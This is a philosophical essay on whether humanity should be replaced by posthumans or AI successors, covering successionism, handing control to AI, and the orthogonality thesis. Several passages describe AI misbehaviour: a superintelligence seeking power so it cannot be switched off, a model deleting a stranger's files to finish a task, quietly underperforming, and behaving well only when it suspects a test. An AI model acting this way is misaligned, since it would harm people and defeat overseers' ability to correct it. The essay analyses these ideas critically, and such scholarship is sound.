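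Rueda answers with what other writers have called the chimpanzee challenge. Bostrom himself has said that human limitations keep us from imagining posthuman capacities, just as a chimpanzee would struggle to imagine human ones. If so, it is hard for us to know what posthumans would value. Rueda also quotes Anders Sandberg, who has written about enhancement with Savulescu, as saying that posthumans "may mostly value things we are unable to care about".

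Bostrom can fairly reply that health and intelligence are useful for almost any purpose, so posthumans would probably be glad of them whatever they valued. A chimpanzee that wanted its descendants to be healthy would not be wrong to want this just because it couldn't imagine an opera. But this doesn't show that posthumans would use their health and intelligence for anything worthwhile, since they could waste a thousand years of perfect health on sorting gravel.

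If posthuman lives were like the best human lives, we would have good evidence that they were worth living, but it would be harder to argue that they were so much better than ours that humanity should make way for them. If posthumans were as far beyond us as we are beyond chimpanzees, their lives might be vastly better, but we would have much less evidence that they were.

Whether replacing humanity raises the expected total value depends on how likely the designers are to be right about what makes a posthuman life good. Suppose such a life is worth 100 if they are right and nothing if they are wrong. With six billion posthumans, the expected total is 600 billion multiplied by the probability that the designers are right. This exceeds the human total of 500 billion only if the probability is above about 83 per cent. The next table shows how the answer changes if there are more posthumans,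 or if a mistake would give their lives negative value.

| Posthumans | Worth of each life if the designers are wrong | Probability that they are right must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 billion | 0 | 83% |
| 6 billion | −100 | 92% |
| 60 billion | 0 | 8% |
| 60 billion | −100 | 54% |

Shiller expects artificial creatures to use resources far more efficiently than humans, so he might prefer the rows with 60 billion. In those rows, if the worst outcome were merely worthless lives, a total utilitarian should accept replacement even with a 90 per cent chance that the designers were wrong. Most people would find that reckless, which may be a good reason to distrust this way of making decisions. But the result means that doubts about what posthumans would value do not by themselves defeat the argument for replacing us.

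Keeping some humans would be safer. A world of five billion humans and three billion posthumans would have a total of 550 billion if the designers were right and 250 billion if they were wrong. Replacing everyone with six billion posthumans would produce 600 billion if they were right and nothing if they were wrong. In the mixed population, humans would also remain to object if the posthumans spent their lives on something worthless, such as sorting gravel.

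Rueda adds that posthumans might be dissatisfied with their own well-being and seek extinction to create something better still. Under Shiller's principle, they too should be replaced if a significantly better successor could be created with little sacrifice, and so should each of their successors. Rueda concludes that we have no duty to bring about our own extinction, and that a full programme of posthuman evolution would be ethically flawed.

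### Whether humanity has value of its own

So far, the case for replacement has depended on the welfare of individuals. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, notes that some philosophers explain the badness of extinction by the flourishing lives that would be lost, while others think humanity itself is worth conserving. Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, develops the second idea. He holds that humanity is valuable for its own sake, or has "final value", and that the appropriate response is to try to sustain it. People treat some works of art this way. A museum would not let an artist paint over a Vermeer, even if the new picture would be better.

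In *Why prevent human extinction?*, Fanciullo (2024) argues that we have no principled way to weigh this extra value against welfare. He imagines a future in which people go on being born indefinitely but every life falls just short of being worth living. He expects Frick and others to agree that extinction would be better than that. Survival would be better if every life were instead barely worth living. Suppose we start with this second future and make the lives bad one at a time. At some point survival stops being better than extinction. If only welfare matters, this happens when the bad lives exactly balance the good ones.

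If humanity has extra value, it should take more bad lives before survival stops being better than extinction, but it is hard to say how many more. If one more is enough, the extra value is tiny and we hardly need it. If it takes many more, any particular number seems arbitrary. A defender might say that over some range neither survival nor extinction is better and they are not exactly equal either, just as it may be impossible to rank Einstein's genius against Bach's. Fanciullo replies that the defender would still have to say where that range ends.

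He admits that this does not show that humanity has no extra value. The difficulty is very common. Nobody can say exactly how many hospital beds a city should give up to save its cathedral, but it would be strange to conclude that the cathedral is worth only the pleasure it gives visitors.

The extra value may not be large enough to prevent replacement. With ten billion humans and six billion posthumans, it would have to be worth more than 100 billion units, or a fifth of the humans' total welfare. With 60 billion posthumans, it would have to be worth more than 5,500 billion, or eleven times that welfare. Frick could reply that we should respond to final value by cherishing and protecting what has it, without adding it to a total. That reply fits the Vermeer well, but he accepts that our reason to preserve humanity could be outweighed if future lives were bad enough.

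Successors might also inherit what makes humanity valuable. In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns quotes Frick's account of what makes humanity special, which includes complex language, rational thought, sensitivity to moral reasons, art and a sense of history. Shiller's creatures could have all of these. Finneron-Burns therefore says that people who still object to replacement have to explain why human bodies matter. Her answer, borrowed from Williams, is that it matters to us that members of our own kind make the art and the discoveries, even if it may not matter to the universe. She defines humanity as human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing. By this definition, humanity would end if a virus destroyed everyone's ability to reason, or if machines replaced us and did everything we do.

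Shiller would see this as bias, since he compares attachment to our species with favouritism towards our own sex or race. But such favouritism usually harms the people passed over. Parents who have a human child instead of a happier artificial one have not harmed the artificial child, because it does not exist. If Shiller is right, they may have made the world less good than it could have been, but this is a much milder criticism than calling them prejudiced.

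### What counts as extinction

In October 2025, Torres's *Call for Abstracts* invited papers for a special issue of the *International Journal of Ethical Leadership* on "Silicon Valley pro-extinctionism", the view that artificial general intelligence, or some other kind of posthuman, ought to replace our species.

Torres's article from the same year separates the process of going extinct from the condition of being extinct. According to what Torres calls equivalence views, extinction is bad only if the process causes suffering or early death, so it would not be bad if everyone freely chose to have no children. Someone with this view could accept the slow, voluntary replacement that Shiller describes without thinking we have any reason to bring it about.

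Other philosophers think being extinct would also be bad, because of everything the world would lack. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick thought that a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes". But he was worried about the loss of happiness, so he might have accepted human extinction if a larger number of happier beings had replaced us.

The word "humanity" can hide this difference. Bostrom has defined it as intelligent life that originated on Earth. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use "human" to include descendants with at least comparable moral status, even if they are not biological. Sauchelli, in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, likewise observes that if some AIs could be some of us, their survival alone might mean we are not extinct. On definitions like these, Shiller's proposal might not count as human extinction. Two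 people can therefore agree that we should prevent human extinction while, as Torres points out, one is trying to create the species that will replace *Homo sapiens* and the other would find that repugnant.

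## Machines built as heirs to an extinct humanity

Shiller thinks humanity should make way for happier successors even if it could survive. Building successors is easier to defend if humanity is going to die out anyway. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, propose humanoid robots as a fallback for that case. They imagine that climate change has become irreversible or incurable viruses keep spreading, but people still have time to prepare. The robots would inherit an Earth where biological humans could no longer live.

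Torres associated this proposal with "digital eugenics". Vilaça (2026), in *Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments*, replies that the proposal recommends neither extinction nor replacement and applies only when extinction is imminent and irreversible. Even *Why I am not a successionist*, an essay against choosing AI over our own descendants, makes an exception for the case where extinction is nearly inevitable.

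### What there would be to save

The case for building the robots runs roughly as follows:

1. Conscious and rational life is valuable in itself, and humans have more of this value than any other species we know of.
2. If there is no such life elsewhere, human extinction would remove most of the value in the universe.
3. When something valuable is about to disappear, we should try to save at least part of it.
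4. Robots could save part of what is valuable about humanity.
5. So if we cannot prevent our extinction, we should build them.

The second step comes from the philosopher Guy Kahane, who thinks a thing's importance depends on how much it contributes to the value of its surroundings. A candle, for example, matters more in a dark room than in a lit one. Bernard Williams would have objected that things are important only to someone, not to the universe. But Lavazza and Vilaça could drop the appeal to the universe, since anyone who would be sorry if nobody ever laughed again has some reason to accept the third step. The fourth step is more doubtful, because it depends on what the robots would be like.

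Torres (2023), in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, distinguishes three events that people call extinction. Terminal extinction happens when *Homo sapiens* dies out forever. Final extinction happens when our species dies out and leaves no successors. Normative extinction happens when our successors lack something they ought to have. The table applies these definitions to five possible futures.

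| After the last human dies | Terminal | Final | Normative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody takes over | Yes | Yes | No |
| Conscious robots continue human projects | Yes | No | No |
| Unconscious robots continue human projects | Yes | No | Yes, if successors ought to be conscious |
| Conscious robots care about nothing we care about | Yes | No | Yes, if successors ought to share our values |
| The AI that killed us turns the planet into paper clips | Yes | No | Yes, on almost any view |

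In the last row, as Torres points out, humanity avoids final extinction only because its killer is also its successor. The robots that Lavazza and Vilaça propose would also prevent final extinction, but that achieves little unless they prevent normative extinction as well. Finneron-Burns, who includes human bodies in her definition of humanity, thinks intelligent life continuing without humans would be no better than humans going extinct. This seems too strong if the robots could be happy, because their happiness would have value even without humanity.

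### Copying Josie

The model for the robots comes from Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun* (2021). A family buys Klara, a robot, as a companion for their daughter Josie, who is seriously ill because of a genetic enhancement. Josie's mother fears her daughter will die and hires an artist to make a perfect likeness of her. Klara has to learn how Josie behaves and thinks so that she can become Josie if the girl dies.

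Lavazza and Vilaça suggest that a dying humanity could do this on a large scale. Each robot would study one person and adopt that person's posture, voice, knowledge, tastes and affections. It would receive memories as stories, images, sounds and smells rather than through brain uploading, which Lavazza and Vilaça do not expect to happen. Other robots would combine average human psychology with a selection of desirable traits, without copying any particular person.

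Josie's mother wants a copy of her daughter because she expects to outlive Josie and miss her. In the novel Josie recovers, and Klara later concludes that she could not have replaced her, because what was special about Josie was in the people who loved her. After human extinction, none of the people who loved the originals would be left, only copies of them that behave lovingly towards other copies.

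Lavazza and Vilaça doubt that anyone could build billions of such robots, so someone would have to choose whom to copy. They wonder about favouring the young or excluding criminals. They also suggest that, if conscious beings have the most value, we should favour people with the richest inner lives, such as artists, or old people who have been through a lot. This advice is strange because they expect the robots to be unconscious. A novelist's inner life would end when she died, and her robot would keep only her way of describing it, which her books already preserve.

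### The "ultimate algorithm"

Lavazza and Vilaça would give every robot certain traits, such as rationality, an aversion to harming others and a tendency to appreciate what humans appreciate. They would filter out antisocial tendencies, either by preventing the robots from learning them or by inhibiting them. Harris's objection that people should be free to do wrong seems weaker here, since the robots would not lose a freedom they once had. But the filter might not last, because robots that had to compete for scarce energy could learn to be aggressive.

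It is also hard to say how kind our successors should be. Lavazza and Vilaça ask whether a population of gentle, submissive Klaras would make the best society, and observe that toughness sometimes helps people live together. Humans disagree about this, and a vote seems unlikely to settle it before they go extinct. Lavazza and Vilaça would therefore leave the decision to a machine-learning system they call the ultimate algorithm. It would analyze what humans have accomplished, then select whom to copy and which traits would make our successors "the best expression of the value of terrestrial life" and able to survive.

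To do this, the algorithm would need a standard for comparing candidates. Suppose a gentle design scores 9 out of 10 for kindness and 5 for survival, while a tough design scores 5 and 8. The gentle design wins by 14 to 13 if kindness and survival count equally, but the tough design wins by 21 to 19 if survival counts double. The algorithm could not work out which weighting is right from data about robots, however much it had.

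The system could learn a weighting from human judgements, but its designers would then have to decide whose judgements to use, since monks and generals would probably give different answers. Learning from history would not avoid the problem, because history includes both slavery and its abolition, and someone would still have to tell the system which was an accomplishment.

Lavazza and Vilaça see part of this difficulty. They admit that both data and designers can be biased, and they want the system to be fair and its reasoning open to inspection. They hope that the best experts, with the whole world supervising them, could make it as neutral as possible. But the world would have to settle much of what it wanted the system to decide before it could agree on how to supervise it. Even training the system to favour non-violence, as they suggest, means siding with some human traditions against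 others.

Their suggestion that people could vote to let the algorithm choose is a better defence. People often accept a procedure without agreeing about the result, as neighbours do when they let a judge settle a boundary. Such a vote could end the argument in time to build something, but it would not show that the algorithm had chosen well. And people who could foresee which objective would favour their side would argue about the objective instead.

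The algorithm would be more useful for factual questions, such as whether a community with a few tough members lasts longer than one where everyone is gentle. The answers might remove disagreements that rest on mistakes. But nobody could test the final choice, because a planet run by robots would exist only after everyone who could correct it was dead. That is a good reason to build robots with varied characters, which Lavazza and Vilaça allow.

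### Glannon's doubts

The philosopher Walter Glannon wrote a commentary on the proposal. Judging by the reply in *Ways of Addressing Human Extinction* (2024), he asked whether creating such beings could produce value, whether they would be categorically distinct from us, and whether beings without our "freedom to fall" would be superior to us.

Lavazza and Vilaça answer the question about difference partly by citing an experiment by Mei and colleagues. ChatGPT-4 took a personality test and played games that measure trust, fairness and cooperation, and it behaved much like human participants from dozens of countries. This is modest evidence of kinship, because a system trained on human writing would probably give human-like answers whether or not it cared about fairness. Lavazza and Vilaça also address the freedom to fall. They expect that the robots would need some freedom to cope with a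 changing environment and would make mistakes.

They also concede that the robots would rest on human concepts "in all relevant respects", so nobody could guarantee that the robots would be much better than we are. If the robots were totally different from us, human norms would not apply to them.

This may concede slightly too much. Octopuses are very different from us, yet we can still say that pain is bad for an octopus. It makes much less sense to call an octopus generous or cowardly. Similarly, we might be able to say that very alien successors were suffering, but not that they were morally better versions of ourselves, because for that we would need to find in them something like the virtues we already recognise.

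### Heirs without experiences

Most philosophers agree that being conscious means having experiences. Lavazza and Vilaça think conscious robots are a long way off, but argue that unconscious ones would still be worth building. Such robots could preserve human knowledge and behave as moral people do. They might also restart life from chemicals, or speed up the evolution of simple organisms until conscious beings existed again. The Earth would keep part of its value and could later recover the rest.

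Erler (2024), in *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, doubts that the robots themselves would add much. Few people would want to extend their lives if they would be unaware of anything during the extra years, even if they became brilliant pianists. Erler also imagines a world where systems like the game-playing program AlphaZero keep advancing science and culture with no conscious observer. It is hard to see what would be good about such a world.

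The possibility of restarting life is a much better reason to build unconscious robots, which would then be valuable like a seed bank. But the robots would have to raise the new conscious beings. If the robots treated them as laboratory stock, leaving the Earth empty might have been kinder. So even heirs with no interests of their own would need to act as if other beings' interests mattered.

In their reply to Erler, *That's Why is Worth Continuing to Think About Our Successors* (2024), Lavazza and Vilaça accept that a perfectly obedient, unconscious AI would not preserve the value that humans have. They suggest that successors might be hybrids containing brain organoids, tiny models of the brain grown from human cells. The organoids might make consciousness more likely, but living tissue needs oxygen and nutrients, and the point of using robots was that they could do without these on a ruined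 planet.

People would also struggle to tell whether they had succeeded. Susan Schneider and Edwin Turner proposed testing a machine by asking whether it thinks of itself as more than its physical self, and how it handles ideas such as reincarnation and swapping bodies. Lavazza and Vilaça remark that advanced language models could easily pass unless their training prevented it. These models have learned from a vast amount of human writing on such subjects, so passing would be very weak evidence of success.

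Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, is less worried that robots might feel nothing. We can only infer that other people are conscious, mostly from what they do, and he thinks we should judge robots the same way. He concludes that we should worry no more about robots feeling nothing than about future humans feeling nothing. But behavior is weaker evidence of consciousness in robots, because other people have brains like ours and nobody built them to imitate a conscious being. A robot built to copy Josie would act as if it had her feelings whether or not it had any.

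### Insurance that pays nobody back

Erler also suggests that the money and effort might do more good if spent on preventing extinction. Lavazza and Vilaça answer that people could do both, and compare the robots to an insurance policy. Erler had already granted that having no plan for the worst case might be irresponsible. But resources are limited, and the comparison with insurance is weak because everyone who pays for this policy will be dead before it pays out.

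How much to spend on a programme to build robot heirs depends heavily on whether the robots would be conscious. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 10 per cent chance of extinction and that the programme has an even chance of working. If unconscious robots would preserve 5 per cent of the value of humanity's future, the programme saves 0.25 per cent of that value on average. If conscious robots would preserve 80 per cent, it saves 4 per cent. If the same money could instead cut the risk of extinction from 10 to 9 per cent, it would save 1 per cent. Prevention would then be four times as good as building unconscious robots, but a quarter as good as building conscious ones.

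The policy would be least reliable if the threat came from AI. Lavazza and Vilaça suggest that a network of successors might stop a destructive superintelligence. Erler points out that people who had built a friendly network this powerful would presumably have solved AI safety, and could use the network to save humanity instead. Lavazza and Vilaça also suggest that a superintelligence that killed us might itself be a kind of successor, since humans would have created and educated it. Erler thinks it would probably be a poor one, because in the usual scenarios it is an unconscious tool pursuing a badly chosen goal, such as giving everyone cancer to find a cure faster.

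### Outliving one's own species

Erler considers whether some of us might survive human extinction. On the psychological view of identity that Parfit discussed, people survive through an overlapping chain of memories, beliefs and desires. The chain does not require unbroken consciousness, which humans lack anyway. If memories and desires are defined by what they do rather than how they feel, an unconscious robot could have them and could belong to the chain. Continuing as a robot might even be good for the person if some things, such as knowledge or success in one's projects, are good for people whether or not they experience them.

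Erler finds some of these assumptions unpersuasive, and thinks the idea is more attractive if the robots are conscious. Humanity would then disappear while its members lived on in another form, which Erler calls a "benign" extinction.

Some would deny that the people had lived on. In *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, Sauchelli contrasts the psychological approach with animalism, the view that each of us is a living human organism. If animalism is true, no robot could be any of us, even if it had our memories.

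Even on the psychological approach, it is doubtful that people would survive as robots that learned by watching them. Suppose Klara had learned to imitate Josie while Josie was still alive and sick. Josie would have had no less reason to want to get well. Dying parents take comfort in their children without expecting to wake up as them, and Josie might have taken some comfort in the robot in the same way.

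### What the dead could still want

Most human interests, such as those in food, medicine and company, would end with the last human. But if Feinberg is right that the living have an interest in what happens to their promises and reputations after they die, the robots could still serve or fail that interest. Scheffler's work suggests that people also have a large stake in the lives of strangers who come after them.

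Danaher describes two of Scheffler's thought experiments. In the first, you will live a long and normal life, but you know that a disaster will destroy all human life thirty days after you die. Scheffler expects this knowledge to fill you with grief and make many of your projects pointless. For example, you might not look for a cure for cancer if there would soon be nobody to use it. In the second, everyone becomes infertile. Nobody dies early, so you need not grieve for your friends or children, but Scheffler expects people to despair anyway. He infers that we care about the survival of people we have no personal connection to.

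These are predictions about how people would feel, and Danaher admits that his argument will not persuade anyone who doesn't share the reaction. One can also exaggerate the reaction, since people in an infertile world could still enjoy a good dinner with friends, and nurses would still have patients. But it is plausible for much of science, art and politics, whose results people hope will outlast them.

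Danaher argues that artificial offspring could meet this need:

1. The human-like lives that continue after we die are an important source of meaning in our own lives.
2. We have reason to pursue projects that are more likely to secure what gives our lives meaning.
3. Creating artificial offspring is more likely to secure such later lives than having biological offspring.
4. So we have reason to create artificial offspring.

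He doesn't want people to stop having children, and thinks humanity could follow both routes at once. His main reason for the third step is that robots would be tougher. They would not need air or water, could avoid our diseases and might live long enough to travel to other stars. Their lives might also contain less suffering than those of biological children, which he counts as another advantage. Unlike Shiller, though, he bases his argument mainly on what the robots would do for people alive now, and says that what happens to the robots "matters because of how it affects us."

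The third step is easiest to accept when humans can no longer have biological descendants, as in Lavazza and Vilaça's scenario. The last people alive could finish a symphony or a proof knowing that somebody would take it up. The robots would then serve human interests while humans still existed, by making those people's last years more worth living.

Machine heirs would serve our interest in having our projects continue only if they really cared about those projects. According to Danaher, Scheffler imagines a pill that would make people falsely believe there will be future generations, and thinks the prospect of taking it would not reassure us. Similarly, robots that only pretended to love music would be cheating the composer. Danaher requires artificial offspring to share many of our values and interests, and not to be drastically more intelligent than we are, because they might then stop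 caring about our projects.

Their toughness could also end some of those projects. Robots that could not get cancer would have no use for a cure. Danaher replies that seeking knowledge, making art and relieving suffering depend little on having a biological body. This is believable for mathematics, but he also expects that artificial offspring need not feel pain as we do. If they hardly suffered, a doctor could not hope that they would carry on her life's work.

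Another critic, Mark Johnston, says that Scheffler's view turns life into a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays earlier investors with later investors' money. Each generation would get its meaning from the next, and the last would get none. Durable robots would only postpone that last generation. Danaher claims only that a longer future is better, and he doubts that the troubles of some distant generation would make our lives now meaningless. That seems right, since a doctor who saves a child has done something worthwhile even if the child never has children.

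Robots could serve some interests of the dead without sharing their values. An executor can carry out a will that she thinks is silly, and robots with a sense of duty could tend graves, keep promises and correct lies about the dead. But someone who spent her life writing songs probably wanted people to enjoy them. A robot that preserved the recordings for a million years but never felt like playing one would not have given her what she wanted.

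## Whether a superior AI would share human values

Lavazza and Vilaça would support building machine heirs only if humanity were dying out anyway. Daniel Faggella, who hosts a podcast about what should come after humans, thinks we should want such heirs even if it isn't. In his essay *A Worthy Successor*, he says that advanced AI should aim to create an entity more capable, more intelligent and better able to survive than all of humanity, and therefore of greater moral value.

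### Faggella's worthy successor

Faggella compares consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that happens to carry it. He thinks the capacity for experience may be the most precious thing in the universe, and that AI might spread it much further than we can, so he thinks a worthy successor would have to be conscious. It would also have to keep expanding its *potentia*, a term he takes from Spinoza for the powers that help a living thing persist. Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, takes him to mean that we have a duty to create a superior species and then step aside. Shapiro used to believe something similar.

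At a symposium in New York, Faggella said it would be silly to try to preserve the human species as it is. This view is understandable. If early fish had stopped evolution to protect fish, there would never have been any music or jokes, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if humans were the best possible creatures.

That is a good reason to think that better lives than ours are possible, but it does not follow that fish should have wanted lives better than their own to emerge. Fish gained nothing from music, and humans killed and ate many of them. A conscious AI with ever-growing powers would have both of the traits that Faggella looks for, and it could still treat us just as badly. He also infers a being's moral value from its capabilities, and we saw little reason to accept that step in the dispute about post-persons.

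Guests on Faggella's podcast have described different successors. In *Martin Rees*, the British astronomer discusses his belief that humanity is a stepping stone between Darwinian life and a new form of intelligence. According to the episode's title, we should step aside if our successors are conscious. In *Joe Carlsmith*, the successor is a wiser civilisation that uses AI. Humans could belong to such a civilisation, so they would not necessarily have to step aside for it.

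### How far such views have spread

In a 2026 Vox article quoted in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (Torres 2026), Sigal Samuel defines AI successionists as people who think that AI is "our rightful heir" and could become morally superior to us. They conclude that it is wrong to keep AI down, or even to align it with human values, and that we should hand over the world to it even if we go extinct. Torres objects that the term leaves out people who reject this view but still want posthumans to replace our species, as long as the posthumans are transformed versions of us.

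Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award, the highest award in computer science, in 2025, has spoken favourably of AI succession. According to Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal essay, he compared AIs to children and asked whether a parent would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. When the interviewer asked about AIs wiping out humanity, Sutton said he did not think there was "anything sacred about human DNA".

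More people may support a weaker idea, which Williams (2026) calls handoverism in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*. It is the belief that humanity should hand control to an all-powerful AI, which would then decide the future of our species. Someone could believe this and still hate the thought of human extinction. Williams reports an estimate by the writer Ruxandra Teslo that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports handover, and says that the general public strongly opposes it. The week before Williams's piece, Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, denied that he or his company supports handover.

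Teslo's figure in *Handing over humanity* (2026) is a rough guess, made three weeks after Teslo moved to San Francisco. Some of the support may also be closer to resignation. An employee of a large AI company told Teslo that permanent rule by an AI was not his preferred outcome, but that he saw no other option once superintelligence existed and thought it much better than everyone dying. Even so, the disagreement has practical effects. Qureshi, summarising an interview with the writer Jasmine Sun, reports her worry that it is hard to advance safety policy when prominent people cannot agree that humans should stay in control.

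*The Memetics of AI Successionism* explains the spread of these ideas psychologically. Most people who make AI more powerful know the argument that we would probably lose control of much more powerful minds, and that the future would then not reflect our values. They also want to see themselves as good people. Believing that the machines that took over would be our rightful heirs would let them continue their work and feel good about it. This explanation seems plausible, but a convenient belief can still be true, and it is at least as convenient for humans to believe that nobody should ever replace them.

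### Panickssery's preference for her own kind

Nina Panickssery, in *Why I am not a successionist*, admits that a definition of value that counts only biological humans would be hard to justify. She rejects successionism because she prefers her own kind. She would not sterilise or kill her relatives so that smarter, kinder and happier people could replace them, and she feels the same way about humanity. Her position resembles that of Williams's resisters, but she explains her preference as biologically hardwired.

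One reader objected that he has a hardwired urge to hurt people who oppose him and works hard to suppress it. Another replied that this urge interferes with other things people want, whereas we can keep a preference for humans without giving up much. The first reader answered that he also wants to maximize happiness, whoever feels it, and that a world full of humans might leave no room for AIs that can feel. The first reader is right that a preference's biological origin cannot justify it. But the urge to hurt opponents is bad because it harms them, and our preference for humans does not harm AIs that nobody has built.

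*Alignment and succession* contains a more serious objection. If everyone is allowed to pursue their own desires, AI researchers may build a powerful AI because they want to, and the AI may take over the universe because it wants to. Panickssery expects most people to share her preference and hopes they will work together to prevent humanity's end. That could be enough to stop the researchers, who are few and live among people who disagree with them. But it would give the AI no reason to hold back unless the AI cared somewhat about what humans want.

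Panickssery makes an exception for very gradual change, if each generation comes from the one before and endorses the next. She compares this to our evolution from chimpanzees, and contrasts it with a story in which chimpanzees raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees, and take over the planet. Either case might produce equally admirable creatures, but only in the first would they be the chimpanzees' descendants.

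Her example suggests that endorsement matters less to her than descent. Our ape ancestors never endorsed anything about us, and a city would probably have frightened them. Descent is also a weak guarantee that values will last, because small losses in each generation can compound until almost nothing remains.

She would extend the exception to some strange cases. If someone uploaded her family to a computer and simulated thousands of generations very quickly, she thinks she could perhaps accept their descendants repopulating the world. But the simulation would have to be free of errors and include every intermediate life in full, because she values her children for more than their capacity to produce grandchildren. She is unsure whether she would edit her own genes one at a time until she became her own remote descendant, but thinks she might if she could reflect on each step. Companies that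 train AI systems are doing nothing like this, because their systems learn from human writing without anyone living through the stages in between.

Hughes (2026), in *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans*, makes a similar distinction. Besides defending species-relativism, Agar had argued that radically enhanced beings would come to see their interests as separate from ours. Hughes, a transhumanist whom Agar criticised by name, thinks this is a weak argument against enhancing people gradually and democratically, but a strong one against creating completely alien machine minds. Even if such a mind meant well, he says, people who could not understand it would be living under its rule.

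### Whether better reasoning leads to moral truth

Panickssery and Hughes would have less to worry about if any sufficiently intelligent AI came to care about the right things. The argument that it would, applied to the treatment of humans, could go as follows:

1. Some moral claims are true whatever anyone happens to want.
2. Good enough reasoning can discover these truths.
3. A superintelligent AI would reason well enough to discover them.
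4. An agent that knows what is right will be motivated to do it.
5. It is right to look after humans, or at least not to harm them.
6. So a superintelligent AI would look after humans, or at least not harm them.

The first step is a form of moral realism. The history of ethical argument supports the next two. In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), Singer compares reasoning to an escalator that can carry people further than they meant to go. Someone who defends his own interests in public has to give reasons that others can accept, and may then notice that the same reasons apply to strangers. Many people came to oppose slavery partly because they could not answer the arguments against it.

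Forethought makes a practical case for relying on this kind of reasoning. It would hand decisions to AIs that are willing to update their values after careful philosophical thought, because it expects them to make much better decisions than we would on many important subjects. The alternative is to fix something like current human values in place permanently. Doing that in 1700 would have entrenched slavery, and Forethought argues that a future with values fixed in this way would probably miss almost all of its potential value.

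The change in people's views on slavery is a good reason not to make any generation's values permanent. It is weaker evidence that all reasoners would reach the same values, because the people who changed their minds were all human and already felt some sympathy for others. If good reasoning can lead to more than one set of values, an AI that started out caring about very different things might reason perfectly well and still reach values far from ours.

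The pseudonymous A. Nobody argues that morality comes from biological and social pressures rather than intelligence, so AI has no reason to develop it. But our ability to do arithmetic also evolved, and arithmetic is still true. Evolution does explain why we care about one another, and an AI that wasn't trained to care might lack this concern even if it knew every moral truth.

Stewart (2025) argues in *The human biological advantage over AI* that humans have an advantage because their central nervous system lets them feel pain and joy, and so appreciate what their actions do to others. If he is right, an AI without feelings might not properly understand morality. But psychopaths have nervous systems too, and many of them knowingly hurt people, so being able to feel pain does not guarantee that someone minds when others feel it.

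Psychopaths are also a problem for step 4. Some philosophers reply that someone who isn't motivated at all by the thought that cruelty is wrong does not really believe it is wrong. If they are right, psychopaths are no longer a problem for step 4, but step 3 becomes harder to defend, because an AI could predict every human moral judgement without believing any of them.

Even someone who finds each step likely should be cautious about the conclusion. If she is 80 per cent confident of each of the first five steps, and treats them as independent, she should be only about 33 per cent confident that all five are true. The fifth step may be the weakest. The moral truth could favour whoever can be happiest, as Shiller's argument for replacement does, and a superior AI that discovered this might see little reason to preserve us.

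### Bostrom's orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom argues for the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. By intelligence, he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He thinks we can easily imagine a superintelligence whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Such a machine would understand why humans find its goal pointless, but that understanding would not give it a reason to stop counting.

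The orthogonality thesis is compatible with moral realism. Bostrom allows that there might be moral facts that would move any fully rational agent. A machine could still be superb at planning and lack whatever else full rationality requires. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that skill at planning leads to goodness. It doesn't refute someone who says that a truly superior being would also be fully rational, but that view makes goodness part of what "superior" means, so it doesn't settle whether a powerful AI would be good.

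Pinker agrees that intelligence doesn't imply any particular goal, and in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) he finds this reassuring, because it means intelligence doesn't bring a lust for conquest any more than it brings kindness. Bostrom replies that a machine could seek power just as a means to its goal. The sand counter would count more reliably if it had more computers and nobody could switch it off or change its goal. Almost any final goal gives an agent similar reasons to seek power, so a machine that had nothing against humans could still take what they need to live.

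The orthogonality thesis is about what is possible and gives little indication of what is likely. Nobody is trying to build an AI whose goal is to count grains of sand. Companies train their models on vast amounts of human writing and then reward them for behaving well, so the models might take on many human values. If they do, the reason will be their training and not their superior intelligence. A badly trained AI would not become good just because it was much more intelligent.

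### What tests of AI models could show

Researchers could test something close to step 4 by comparing what an AI model calls harmful with what it does. Suppose a model said, when asked, that deleting a stranger's files would be harmful, but then deleted them to finish a task faster. That would count against step 4 if the model had really judged the deletion to be wrong.

An AI that calls something harmful might not be making a moral judgement. It can learn from human writing what people usually call harmful and repeat it, just as a child can recite a rule that means nothing to her.

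An AI that shared human scruples could still let people down. Employees who disapprove of a project sometimes work slowly on it without saying so, and an AI that inherited human values could also have inherited this habit.

No test of this kind could settle how a much wiser agent would behave. Someone who believes in convergence can answer any bad result by saying that the model did not reason well enough. That may be true, but anyone who always gives this answer will have no evidence for convergence until an AI exists that may be too powerful to correct. Good results would also be hard to interpret, since a model might behave well only because it suspects a test, and behave differently once it has real power.

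### What happens if one value is missing

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, argues that an AI trained to have nearly all of our values could still ruin the future if it lacked just one. His main example is boredom, meaning our desire not to do the same thing over and over. A mind with every human value except this one might find the single best experience and replay it until the end of time. He compares this to dialling nine digits of a ten-digit phone number correctly, which does not connect you to someone 90 per cent similar to the person you wanted.

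An intelligent agent need not develop human-like boredom, even though it must try new things to find out what works best. Yudkowsky considers this in a related essay, *In Praise of Boredom*. An agent that explored only for this reason would stop when exploring was no longer worth the effort, and would then repeat the best thing it had found. Humans want variety even when they know what they like best, so few people would eat their favourite meal every day for ever.

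The fragility of value depends on how different goods combine. Suppose there are ten human values and we score a future from 0 to 1 on each. In the middle column of the table, the future's worth is the average of the ten scores, and in the last column it is their product.

| The future scores | Worth if goods add up | Worth if goods multiply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 on all ten values | 100% | 100% |
| 1 on nine and 0.5 on the tenth | 95% | 50% |
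| 1 on nine and 0 on the tenth | 90% | 0% |
| 0.9 on all ten | 90% | 35% |

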